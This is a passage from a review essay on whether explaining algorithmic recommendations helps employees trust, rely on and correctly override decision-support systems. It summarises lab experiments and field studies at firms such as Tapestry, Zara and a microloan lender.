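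Participants' suspicion in the first experiment was reasonable, because they had ten data points per product and did not know that demand had no trend. If sales had been rising, an average would have been too low, and a stock planner would have been right to discount it. A firm that discloses a simple method may therefore also need to explain why that method is enough for the task. The same applies to the readable models that Rudin recommends, since a loan officer who can check a scorecard line by line may decide it is too crude to follow.

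People do not seem to expect that an explanation could make them less likely to follow an algorithm's advice. Haubitz and colleagues asked 450 students in an operations management class whether they would want to know how an algorithm that advised them worked, and about 95% said yes. When the same class did an exercise on choosing which spare parts to stock, students who received an explanation followed the algorithm's advice less often than those who did not, although the advice was optimal.

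### Explanations and track records

Lee and See argue that a good track record can build trust without any explanation. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared the effects of track record and explanation. Participants predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Some also saw a chart of the inputs that influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some received outcome feedback, which told them after each case what had happened, and some received both or neither.

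Ahn and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 800 and 711 people. Outcome feedback increased the weight people put on the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations each time. The charts increased it by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, and only one of the four estimates was statistically significant. The researchers call this weight behavioural trust, but it measures reliance. Neither the feedback nor the charts made people's predictions much more accurate.

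Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues measured both stated trust in AI and use of its advice in one experiment, reported in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Online participants ran a simulated bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. For 30 rounds, 516 of them saw an AI's suggested order after choosing their own, and could keep theirs or switch. Switching was usually wise, because fewer than one participant in ten earned more than the AI would have. At the end, they rated their trust in AI.

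| What people saw besides the suggested order | Stated trust (1–7) | Share of rounds in which they followed it |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI | 4.09 | 45% |
| Why the AI recommends what it does | 4.19 | 47% |
| How it calculates the order, step by step | 3.93 | 40% |
| Both the why and the how | 4.33 | 36% |
| The AI's total earnings beside their own | 4.84 | 48% |

Only the display of earnings clearly raised reported trust. People who received both explanations reported slightly more trust than people who received neither, but followed the AI significantly less often. Altintas and colleagues concluded from participants' comments that seeing the calculation led people to believe mistakenly that they could do it better themselves.

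When demand was harder to predict, people also trusted the AI less but followed it more often. Those facing steady demand averaged 4.82 on trust and followed the AI in 38% of rounds, while those facing erratic demand averaged 3.82 and followed it in 48%. The second group may have had even less confidence in their own guesses than in the AI.

The earnings display has two weaknesses as evidence that showing a track record builds trust. Altintas and colleagues recruited the earnings-display group four months after the others, so differences between the recruits could explain some of its higher trust. The display also did not significantly increase use compared with general information alone.

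Seeing a track record can change employees' behaviour even when the record is their own and not the system's. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, ran online experiments with 744 people as workers and 754 as managers. Workers took two short tests and then did a job task that combined them. Managers studied the results of 20 workers, then made 20 hiring decisions, each between two workers whose test scores and gender they could see. They could earn money for choosing the one who had done better at the job task. They then decided whether to leave the hiring to an algorithm. The managers picked the better worker 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the algorithm.

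With only a general description of the algorithm, 34.1% of managers delegated to it. A second group saw the exact formula:

predicted job score = 0.33 × first test + 0.39 × second test − 0.35 if the worker is male + 2.6

A woman who scored 4 and 6 on the tests would have a predicted score of 1.32 + 2.34 + 2.6 = 6.26, and a man with the same results would have 5.91. Although this disclosure was about as full as managers could have asked for, only 32.2% delegated, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

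Managers in a third group did not see the formula but learned how many of their own 20 hires had been right, and whether they had over- or underestimated that number. Of these managers, 49.8% delegated, although the feedback contained nothing new about the algorithm. The feedback had more effect on managers who had overestimated their success, and most of the increase in delegation came from managers who stood to gain by it. The share who made the better choice about delegating rose from 35% to 53%, compared with 36% among those who saw the formula.

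Delegation is a behaviour, so these managers may have trusted themselves less without trusting the algorithm more. An employee deciding whether to follow a recommendation compares the system's judgement with her own, but she learns only about the system from an explanation of it.

Dargnies and colleagues suggest that their formula may have looked too simple to be effective, and that some participants may not have understood it. The first explanation would fit the forecasting experiments. The managers were also recruited online, for a session that lasted about nine minutes. A manager with twenty years of hiring experience might dispute the feedback, and her firm would struggle to produce it because it doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

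Participants playing workers chose whether a manager or the algorithm would decide between them and a rival. When they had a general description of the algorithm, 47% chose it, compared with 51% when they had its formula, again a difference that could be chance. When workers knew that the algorithm ignored gender, 59% chose it. Ignoring gender appears to have made the algorithm more acceptable to them than disclosing the formula did.

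## Do explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones?

Explanations help very little on average, and in several experiments they made people more willing to accept both good and bad recommendations. The broadest evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments. It covers only classification tasks, where people choose between set answers such as "approve" and "decline", and measures the share of decisions they got right.

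| People with a recommendation and an explanation, compared with | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with the recommendation alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's accuracy varies. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 means about five more correct decisions per 100, and an effect of 0.09 means about one more. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the recommendation rather than the explanation.

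Even the one extra decision may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, the risk that flaws such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting distorted its result. The gain from adding an explanation to a recommendation was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaving out only the high-risk experiments lowers the overall gain to 0.07, which could also be due to chance. Experiments that compared people who received recommendations with people who did not showed no such pattern, so the doubt applies only to the benefit of adding explanations.

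Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions produced a gain of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the first figure differs significantly from zero, but the three do not differ significantly from one another, so a firm cannot conclude that attributions work better than counterfactuals. Haag suspects that the effect depends on whether the explanation suits the task. In Herm's study of medical images, for example, explanations of why the system gave its answer took less mental effort and led to better performance than explanations that required people to think through hypothetical changes.

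The near-zero average does not seem to result from large gains in some experiments cancelling out large losses in others. When Haag removed five outliers from the 68 results, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%, while the average gain stayed at about 0.1. A small effect is therefore typical. Explanations could still have offsetting effects within each experiment, if they lead people to accept more right advice and also more wrong advice.

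### What people do with wrong advice

Several recent experiments recorded what people did when the advice was right and when it was wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. The score matched a benchmark that graduate students in organisational psychology had set beforehand for three applicants, but was 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

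Participants could have used the charts to catch the errors, because the bars were too low whenever the score was too low. In one chart, the applicant's final grade and English counted against the application, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. People who saw the charts nevertheless stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to notice such contradictions and move further away from the score. When the scores were accurate, the charts made no measurable difference.

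Participants did notice that something was wrong, since their ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by an average of 27 points out of 100 and from the accurate ones by 15. But when they saw the charts, they moved less far from the inaccurate scores. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved, and it came from an exploratory test that the researchers ran after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed. The charts also raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5.

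In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered its input data so that it was wrong in half the tasks. About half the participants also saw a SHAP chart of the factors behind each of the AI's answers. Over the twelve tasks, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one an average of 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer an average of 0.6 times.

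Matschak and colleagues then asked participants how transparent, how competent and how responsible for the outcome they found the AI. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility, and both views were associated with more harmful switches. But among people with the same views on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. The researchers conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise advice but also gives them reasons not to. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more helpful switches and more harmful ones, to almost exactly the same degree.

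This account is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers randomised only the charts. They measured attitudes with a questionnaire after the tasks, and participants who had often followed the AI might have rated it more highly for that reason. The correlation between receiving a chart and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could be chance in a sample of this size, so the experiment does not show that the charts themselves did harm.

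### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations made decisions slightly more accurate, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. The 240 participants each judged whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three automotive experts had decided the right answers. Participants received advice from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications and was correct for 75% of the cars. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of each group also received written reasons.

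| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict with reasons | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall and separate verdicts with reasons | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

The first two rows show that adding reasons to the overall verdict raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice by four points. This improved accuracy because the AI was right about three cars in four. People gained 0.75 × 4 = 3 points from accepting more right advice and lost 0.25 × 4 = 1 point from accepting more wrong advice. The net gain is two points, almost exactly what the experiment found. The same change in behaviour would not have improved accuracy with an AI that was right half the time, like the one in the experiment by Matschak and colleagues, and would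 have reduced it with an AI that was wrong more often than right.

The last two rows look somewhat better for explanations, since acceptance of right advice rose by five points and acceptance of wrong advice by only one. Across all participants, however, the difference was not statistically significant. All four groups would have done better by always following the AI, which would have given them 75%. When participants overrode it, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

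The separate verdicts were meant to help people spot doubtful cases, because a conflict between the photographs and the specifications might suggest that the overall verdict was unreliable. But showing them made no difference to what people did when the two conflicted. When they agreed, people who saw them accepted more of the right advice but overrode only 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among people who didn't see them. They seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not. An employee who sees several supporting reasons on a screen could make the same mistake, since all of them may come from one model and one set of data.

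### Reviews, law questions and apartments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in earlier experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI had usually been much more accurate than the participants. In one, people trying to identify deceptive reviews got 51% right alone and 75% right with explained advice, but the AI alone got 87% right, so anything that made people follow it more closely would have looked like a success.

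Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission questions (the part of the study that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed). Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people got 82% right alone and the AI got 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence got 89%, so the AI helped them avoid some mistakes and they rejected some of its wrong answers. People who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer did no better, at 88%.

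Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to improve people's decisions when that answer was right and worsen them when it was wrong. The exception was wrong advice about book reviews, where people did slightly better with explanations, possibly because most of them could easily see the AI's mistakes. Poor explanations do not seem to have caused the overall result, because on the reviews, phrases that a researcher picked by hand worked no better than automatic highlights. A lack of motivation does not seem to have caused it either, since participants earned money for each right answer and learned after every answer whether it was right.

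The researchers also tried giving people arguments for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but they were no more accurate overall. To benefit from doubting the AI, they also needed to work out which of its uncertain answers were wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test of the readable models that Rudin recommends. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw the whole formula, while others saw only its prediction. One version of the formula used two facts about each apartment and another used eight, but both gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

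People who saw the two-fact formula understood it, since they were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

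Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment, so they repeated the experiment and showed some participants a note pointing out the odd layout. For those participants, the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A loan officer who studies how a score adds up could likewise miss something strange in the file, and a short warning that the case is unusual might help her more than a fuller explanation of the calculation.

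### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People might accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against what they stand to gain. By this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task from scratch. Otherwise, people will often accept the answer unchecked.

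Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, using 731 people and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI that was right 80% of the time said which one was real. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the line. For a large maze, the others could check it only by solving the maze themselves.

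As the theory predicts, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no measurable difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, or in medium ones. Some participants instead received the route in words ("left, up, right, up") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. In a small further test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

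By contrast, the explanation from an AI that counts calories is hard to check. A person sees a photograph of a meal, the AI's estimate of its calories, and a list of the ingredients with the calories in each. To check the total, the person has to judge how much of each ingredient is on the plate, estimate its calories and add up the results, which is roughly the work of estimating the meal without help. The list therefore does little to show whether the total is right, and someone who doesn't want to do the work can only take the detail as a sign that the system is competent. This could also explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit, because judging the argument for an answer to a law school question takes about as much thought as answering it.

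An explanation can make it easy to spot wrong data but no easier to tell whether the model gives that data the right weight. Suppose a loan officer reads that a missed payment added eight points to an applicant's estimated risk. She can check the file within seconds to see whether the applicant missed a payment. If the record belongs to someone else with the same name, the explanation has helped her catch a serious mistake. But she can't quickly check whether a missed payment should add eight points or three. For that, she would need to compare the repayment records of many similar borrowers, as the model did.

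Fok and Weld make the related argument that transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* uses this argument to interpret its own results. The reasons in that experiment described how the AI had reached its verdict on a car, but gave no new evidence about the car. Participants could judge whether the reasons were convincing, but had little to test them against.

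The hiring experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants had the CV on the same page as the chart and could have quickly compared an applicant's grade with the bar for it, yet the charts still drew them towards inaccurate scores. People may skip even easy checks if they have little reason to make them. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. If an AI is wrong about one maze in five, a person who catches every error gains an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

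Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because anybody can see with certainty that a route crossing a wall is wrong. Employees cannot check a forecast of next month's sales or an estimate of whether a borrower will default in the same way, because nobody can know the outcome at the time of the decision. An explanation can still expose a false or missing fact, but it cannot verify the forecast.

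### Making people think first

If people skip checks they could make, a firm can change how they receive the advice. Researchers call designs that interrupt quick acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". An employee might have to enter her own decision before the recommendation appears, wait to see it, or state why it might be wrong. Medicine and aviation have long used similar methods, such as checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis.

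Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several of these designs on the calorie task. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than with ordinary explanations, but also fewer right ones. The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and a forced pause lowers acceptance of wrong advice by eight percentage points and of right advice by four. People gain 0.25 × 8 = 2 points from the errors they avoid and lose 0.75 × 4 = 3 points from the good advice they reject, so the share of right decisions falls by one point even though over-reliance has fallen.

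These designs can also be unpopular with users. Buçinca and colleagues' participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance often struck people as frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A firm that chose its software by asking staff which version they preferred could therefore end up with the one that protects them least from over-reliance. Staff might also find ways around the design, for example by typing in any first answer to make the recommendation appear.

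Later evidence on whether these designs work is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. All three forcing designs tested failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This is a serious limitation because those people may be the most likely to accept a recommendation without thinking about it.

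Asking people for their own judgement first seems to help in some tasks. In the third apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated all the prices before they learned anything about the formula. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. The researchers think people were more likely to notice an odd layout because they had looked at each apartment before the formula's details could overwhelm them. But these were separate experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed.

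Committing to an answer first does not prevent people from giving up a right one. Everyone in the car-price experiment did this, yet participants switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Matschak and colleagues recommend the practice as a safeguard, along with reminding users that the final decision is theirs, but they did not test either measure.

Requiring an employee to make her own judgement first gives her an opinion to compare with the recommendation, while an easily checked explanation helps her find out which of the two is wrong. A loan officer who has already decided to approve an application will notice that the system disagrees, but without an explanation she can check, she has to choose between its view and her own based on how confident she is in each.

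### Would professionals do better?

One objection to these results is that the participants lacked relevant expertise. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited members of the public online to price apartments in a neighbourhood that most of them presumably did not know. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* deliberately excluded car dealers and professional appraisers. An experienced appraiser might see at once that a stated reason made no sense for a particular car. The reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that expertise makes explanations easier to check, so experiments with lay people should underestimate how much explanations can help employees.

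In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override the AI when it was wrong. But the researchers did not report that explanations helped these participants more than others, so their knowledge may have helped them spot errors with or without an explanation. Explanations might even help experts less. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research on medical imaging in which more detailed AI output helped less experienced people most.

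The hiring experiment provides a more direct test, because 88 of its 218 participants had recruiting experience. Taking that experience into account did not change the results, and Hunsicker and colleagues found no sign that explanations affected recruiters differently. However, with 88 recruiters divided between two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also counted as experienced if they simply said they had selected applicants before, so the group could include both full-time recruiters and people who had once sat on an interview panel.

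Employees will also usually face rarer and subtler errors than the people in these experiments did. Matschak and colleagues had to tamper with their AI's data because its natural mistakes were few and hard to detect. Hunsicker and colleagues made their wrong scores 40% too low, after testing how large an error people would notice. It is therefore more worrying that explanations did not help people catch these large, frequent errors. Rare errors also give employees less reason to keep checking.

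An employee can learn things that a participant in a fifteen-minute experiment cannot. She may use the same system for years, find out how some of her decisions turned out and notice which kinds of case it handles badly. Most of these experiments gave people no such chance. Participants in the used-car, car-price and maze experiments received no feedback during the main task, and those in the first apartment experiment saw true prices only while practising. Trials in which a firm's own staff do their usual work, with real consequences, avoid many of these weaknesses, but they make it harder to tell which recommendations were right.

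## What happened when firms gave employees explanations?

Field studies of employees doing their own jobs have had conflicting results. At a fashion company, stock planners rejected more recommendations when they could understand how the system worked, and their stores sold less. In a lending experiment, evaluators who saw the system's reasons rejected about as many recommendations as those who did not, but made better choices about which to reject. Firms usually change several things at once, so it can be hard to tell whether an explanation caused a result.

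### A readable model at Tapestry

Tapestry, the New York company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, compared two algorithms that advised these allocators. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, half the decisions came with advice from an algorithm the allocators could understand, a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other half came with advice from a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could not trace how this model reached its figures.

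Allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often and got better results with it. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led stores to run out of products more often, sell fewer items and earn less revenue. DeStefano and colleagues limit this finding to when decision-makers feel very uncertain, as people often do when guessing what shoppers will want.

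To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom were decision-makers. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", rejecting a readable algorithm's recommendations because they overestimated how well they understood the process behind them. When a recommendation surprised them, allocators looked for the reason and often made up a story that connected the inputs to the output and justified overruling the recommendation.

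For example, suppose a store sold 6 handbags last week, 14 the week before and 10 the week before that, and the algorithm weights these weeks 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It forecasts 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2 handbags. The allocator can see that last week's poor sales lowered the forecast. She remembers that it rained, decides that the 6 was a fluke and sends 13. She may be right, but sales also vary by chance, and she could have found a story for almost any three numbers. If the opaque model had recommended 9, she would have had no calculation to question.

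Allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". People who are unsure often look to others they expect to know more, and allocators seem to have taken their colleagues' involvement as a sign that the model was sound. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and a model that allocators could not examine.

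The experiment does not show that readability alone lowered acceptance, because the opaque model and the moving average also differed in their inputs and in who had helped build them. An allocator who knows that a three-week average ignores next week's holiday has good reason to override it. But if that had been the main reason for the overrides, they should have increased sales rather than reduced them. Peer involvement is harder to rule out, since allocators might have accepted the moving average as readily as the opaque model if their colleagues had helped design it.

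The readable model may also have seemed too crude, as a simple average did to participants in the forecasting experiments by Haubitz and colleagues. Tapestry might have seen different results if the readable model had looked good enough for the task, or if the opaque one had come with an explanation. The study falls well short of showing that firms should hide how their software works.

### Reasons that loan evaluators could check

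Two experiments in lending come closer to testing explanations themselves, because they varied whether evaluators could see an algorithm's reasons. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage experiment with a large microloan company in Asia. They varied how much information evaluators had about applicants, whether evaluators worked with the algorithm, and whether they could see its explanations. They then compared the results with what the algorithm would have achieved alone.

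Evaluators did not improve on the algorithm's decisions when they had only extensive information or only explanations, but their involvement significantly reduced the default rate when they had both. Lu and Zhang conclude that having both prompted evaluators to think again. Evaluators connected newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections could correct the algorithm's mistakes. Their decisions also became more accurate, and gaps between men and women narrowed.

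For example, an explanation might list an applicant's recent change of address as a reason for doubt. An evaluator with little other information about the applicant can only accept or reject that reason. With a fuller file, she can look into the move and might see that the applicant moved for a better-paid job that started the same month.

This fits later evidence from a company that lends to small businesses. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft information", such as impressions that do not fit easily into a database. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. Unlike Lu and Zhang's study, this one used the company's loan records, so officers who gathered more information may also have been better at their jobs in other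 ways.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, asked when evaluators should depart from an algorithm's advice. Their field experiment had four conditions, varying whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, but the size of the gain varied between conditions.

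Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective and more effective, but did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with the algorithm. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the benefit came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake.

Decisions can improve while the override rate stays the same. In an invented example, a system judges 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, and evaluators override it 60 times whether or not they see its reasons.

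| | Reasons hidden | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that correct a mistake | 33 | 42 |
| Overrides that spoil a right recommendation | 27 | 18 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 906 | 924 |

With explanations, employees got better at choosing which recommendations to override, though they overrode about as many as before. A manager who tracked only the number of overrides would miss this improvement. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the discrimination loss shrinks while the reliance loss stays about the same.

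Wang and colleagues also found that the effect of disagreement was nonlinear, and Lu says that too much disagreement made decisions worse. This has to happen when the system is accurate. In the invented example, the system makes only 100 mistakes, so an evaluator who overrides it 300 times must replace at least 200 right recommendations with wrong decisions. Even if she caught every mistake, she would get only 800 decisions right.

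The most useful cue was what Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction, when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent. For example, an evaluator might see a recommendation to decline alongside reasons that mostly favour the applicant. Such contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm and helped them do so when they should. Evaluators also disagreed more often when they simply judged an application differently from the algorithm, but this did not improve the joint decisions.

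The experiment varied information and disclosure, not the contradictions themselves, so contradictory cases may have differed from the rest in other ways. For instance, they might have been the hardest applications for the algorithm. An apparent contradiction can also be harmless. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, income often counted against an applicant. A loan officer who saw this might suspect an error when the model was only combining income with other inputs.

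Lu told ASU News that the corrections mainly reduced rejections of people who would have repaid, without significantly increasing approvals of people who went on to default. This matters to applicants as well as the lender, since a rejected applicant loses access to credit.

It is safest to treat the two experiments as related evidence from one group of researchers, rather than as independent confirmation of each other. Lu and Zhang wrote up one together and, according to Mindful AI for Better Business and Society's *Research Paper Map*, both also worked on the other with Wang. The designs are similar too, since both varied the amount of information and the availability of explanations. Wang and colleagues cite the earlier paper as separate work, but in their abstract they do not name the lender or say whether the experiments share data.

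Lu and Zhang found that evaluators improved on the algorithm only when they had both extensive information and explanations, whereas Wang and colleagues found some benefit in all four conditions. The choice of outcome might explain part of this difference. Lu and Zhang's main result concerns the default rate, which would barely change when evaluators approved good applicants whom the algorithm had wrongly turned down.

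### Reasons that confirm what an employee already thinks

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes an experiment with less favourable results for explanations. The experiment ran at a public employment agency in a European country from October 2019 to June 2020. When a jobseeker registered, a counsellor had to analyse the person's risk, run a machine-learning model and look at its assessment. Counsellors in the treatment group also saw a SHAP chart of the six inputs that had contributed most to the assessment. Each counsellor then kept the model's assessment or replaced it with her own.

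The researchers conclude that explanations can bias decisions no matter how accurate the model is. When the listed reasons match a counsellor's own beliefs about how things work, she becomes overconfident in that assessment. A match shows only that she and the model weigh something the same way, and they could both be making the same mistake. This may be especially likely if the model learned from past decisions by people like her.

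The loan evaluators and the counsellors may both have compared the system's reasons with their own beliefs. A conflict gave the evaluators a reason to look again, while agreement may have reassured the counsellors without giving them new evidence. If so, explanations will do little to help employees notice errors that seem reasonable to them.

### Showing Zara's managers what the system was for

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, gave its managers feedback on the result its pricing system was designed to achieve, without explaining how the system worked. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how managers used the system over seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013.

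At Zara, one manager per country sets clearance prices, usually each week. A system forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Because managers' bonuses rose with revenue, Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily. But in the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed only 61.0% of the recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46.4%.

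Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving alone. Before they had the system, they divided the remaining stock by current weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would last beyond the end of the sale. The new screen still prominently displayed the number of weeks the stock would last, and managers still seemed to act on it. The probability that a manager departed from the recommendation rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out.

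Following the old rule sells all the stock but can bring in less money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left for the last week of a sale. It would sell 60 at €40, for €2,400, or all 100 at €20, for €2,000. The higher price brings in €400 more but leaves 40 coats unsold, which a manager used to watching stock will notice.

Zara made two changes to draw attention to revenue. In summer 2011, the screen began to show a score for each product group:

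revenue score = clearance revenue ÷ value of the initial stock at regular prices

If the coats normally cost €80, the initial stock is worth €8,000, so the higher clearance price gives a score of 30% and the lower one 25%. Showing managers this score had no measurable effect on how often they followed recommendations. In summer 2012, Zara also began showing managers their own score for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store managers'.

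A manager who sees that her score is 30, and that it was 34 at the same point last year, knows that she is falling behind, which she couldn't tell from the 30 alone. In Lee and See's terms, the comparison helped managers understand the system's purpose and judge their own results by it, but didn't explain the system's process. In this way it was much like the feedback that Dargnies and colleagues gave hiring managers.

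The effect was largest among franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations. Their adherence rose by about 15 points, while adherence among those who had followed the most fell by almost 5 points. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high values to move back towards the average without any intervention.

Zara made each change for all managers at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used own-store managers as a comparison group, although these managers saw the same new screens. Unlike franchise managers, they also had to use the system, worked together at headquarters and had helped improve its interface, all of which could affect adherence. Something else that changed for franchises in 2012 could therefore explain some of the increase.

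Higher adherence also does not establish that decisions improved. Revenue scores were generally higher in 2013 than in 2010, but many things can change a fashion retailer's sales in three years. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the system's prices earn more. The records also do not include what managers would have charged without the recommendation.

### When experience or colleagues contradict the system

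Peer involvement may have mattered at Zara as it did at Tapestry, since the managers who had helped improve the interface followed its advice more often from the start. Colleagues can also make employees less willing to follow a system. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied drivers on a large ride-hailing platform that had begun recommending where to go. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it did not fit their own experience of a place at that time of day, or when other drivers' actions contradicted it.

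This study concerns recommendations rather than explanations, but it suggests that employees would weigh an explanation against their own experience and what they see their peers do. Suppose an app recommends that a driver go to the stadium on a Tuesday, when she has often waited an hour there for a fare. If she also sees other drivers leaving, a general account of how the algorithm forecasts demand probably won't persuade her to go. She might reconsider if the app told her that a concert there ends in twenty minutes, because that would explain why tonight is different.

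Drivers may be right to reject such advice. Their colleagues may know about a closed road, and a platform may want drivers spread across a city even when some would earn more by staying where they are.

In *Algorithm Augmented Work*, a study of IT support staff, Allen and Choudhury (2022) argue that experience makes people better at spotting inaccurate advice but more averse to accurate advice. They expect people with moderate experience to gain most from an algorithm, because the ability to spot bad advice grows more and more slowly with practice, while aversion is more common among experts. This could complicate the hope that explanations will work better for professionals than for online participants, since experienced employees are better equipped to check the system's reasons but may also be quicker to dismiss them.

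### A score that hardly moved admissions officers

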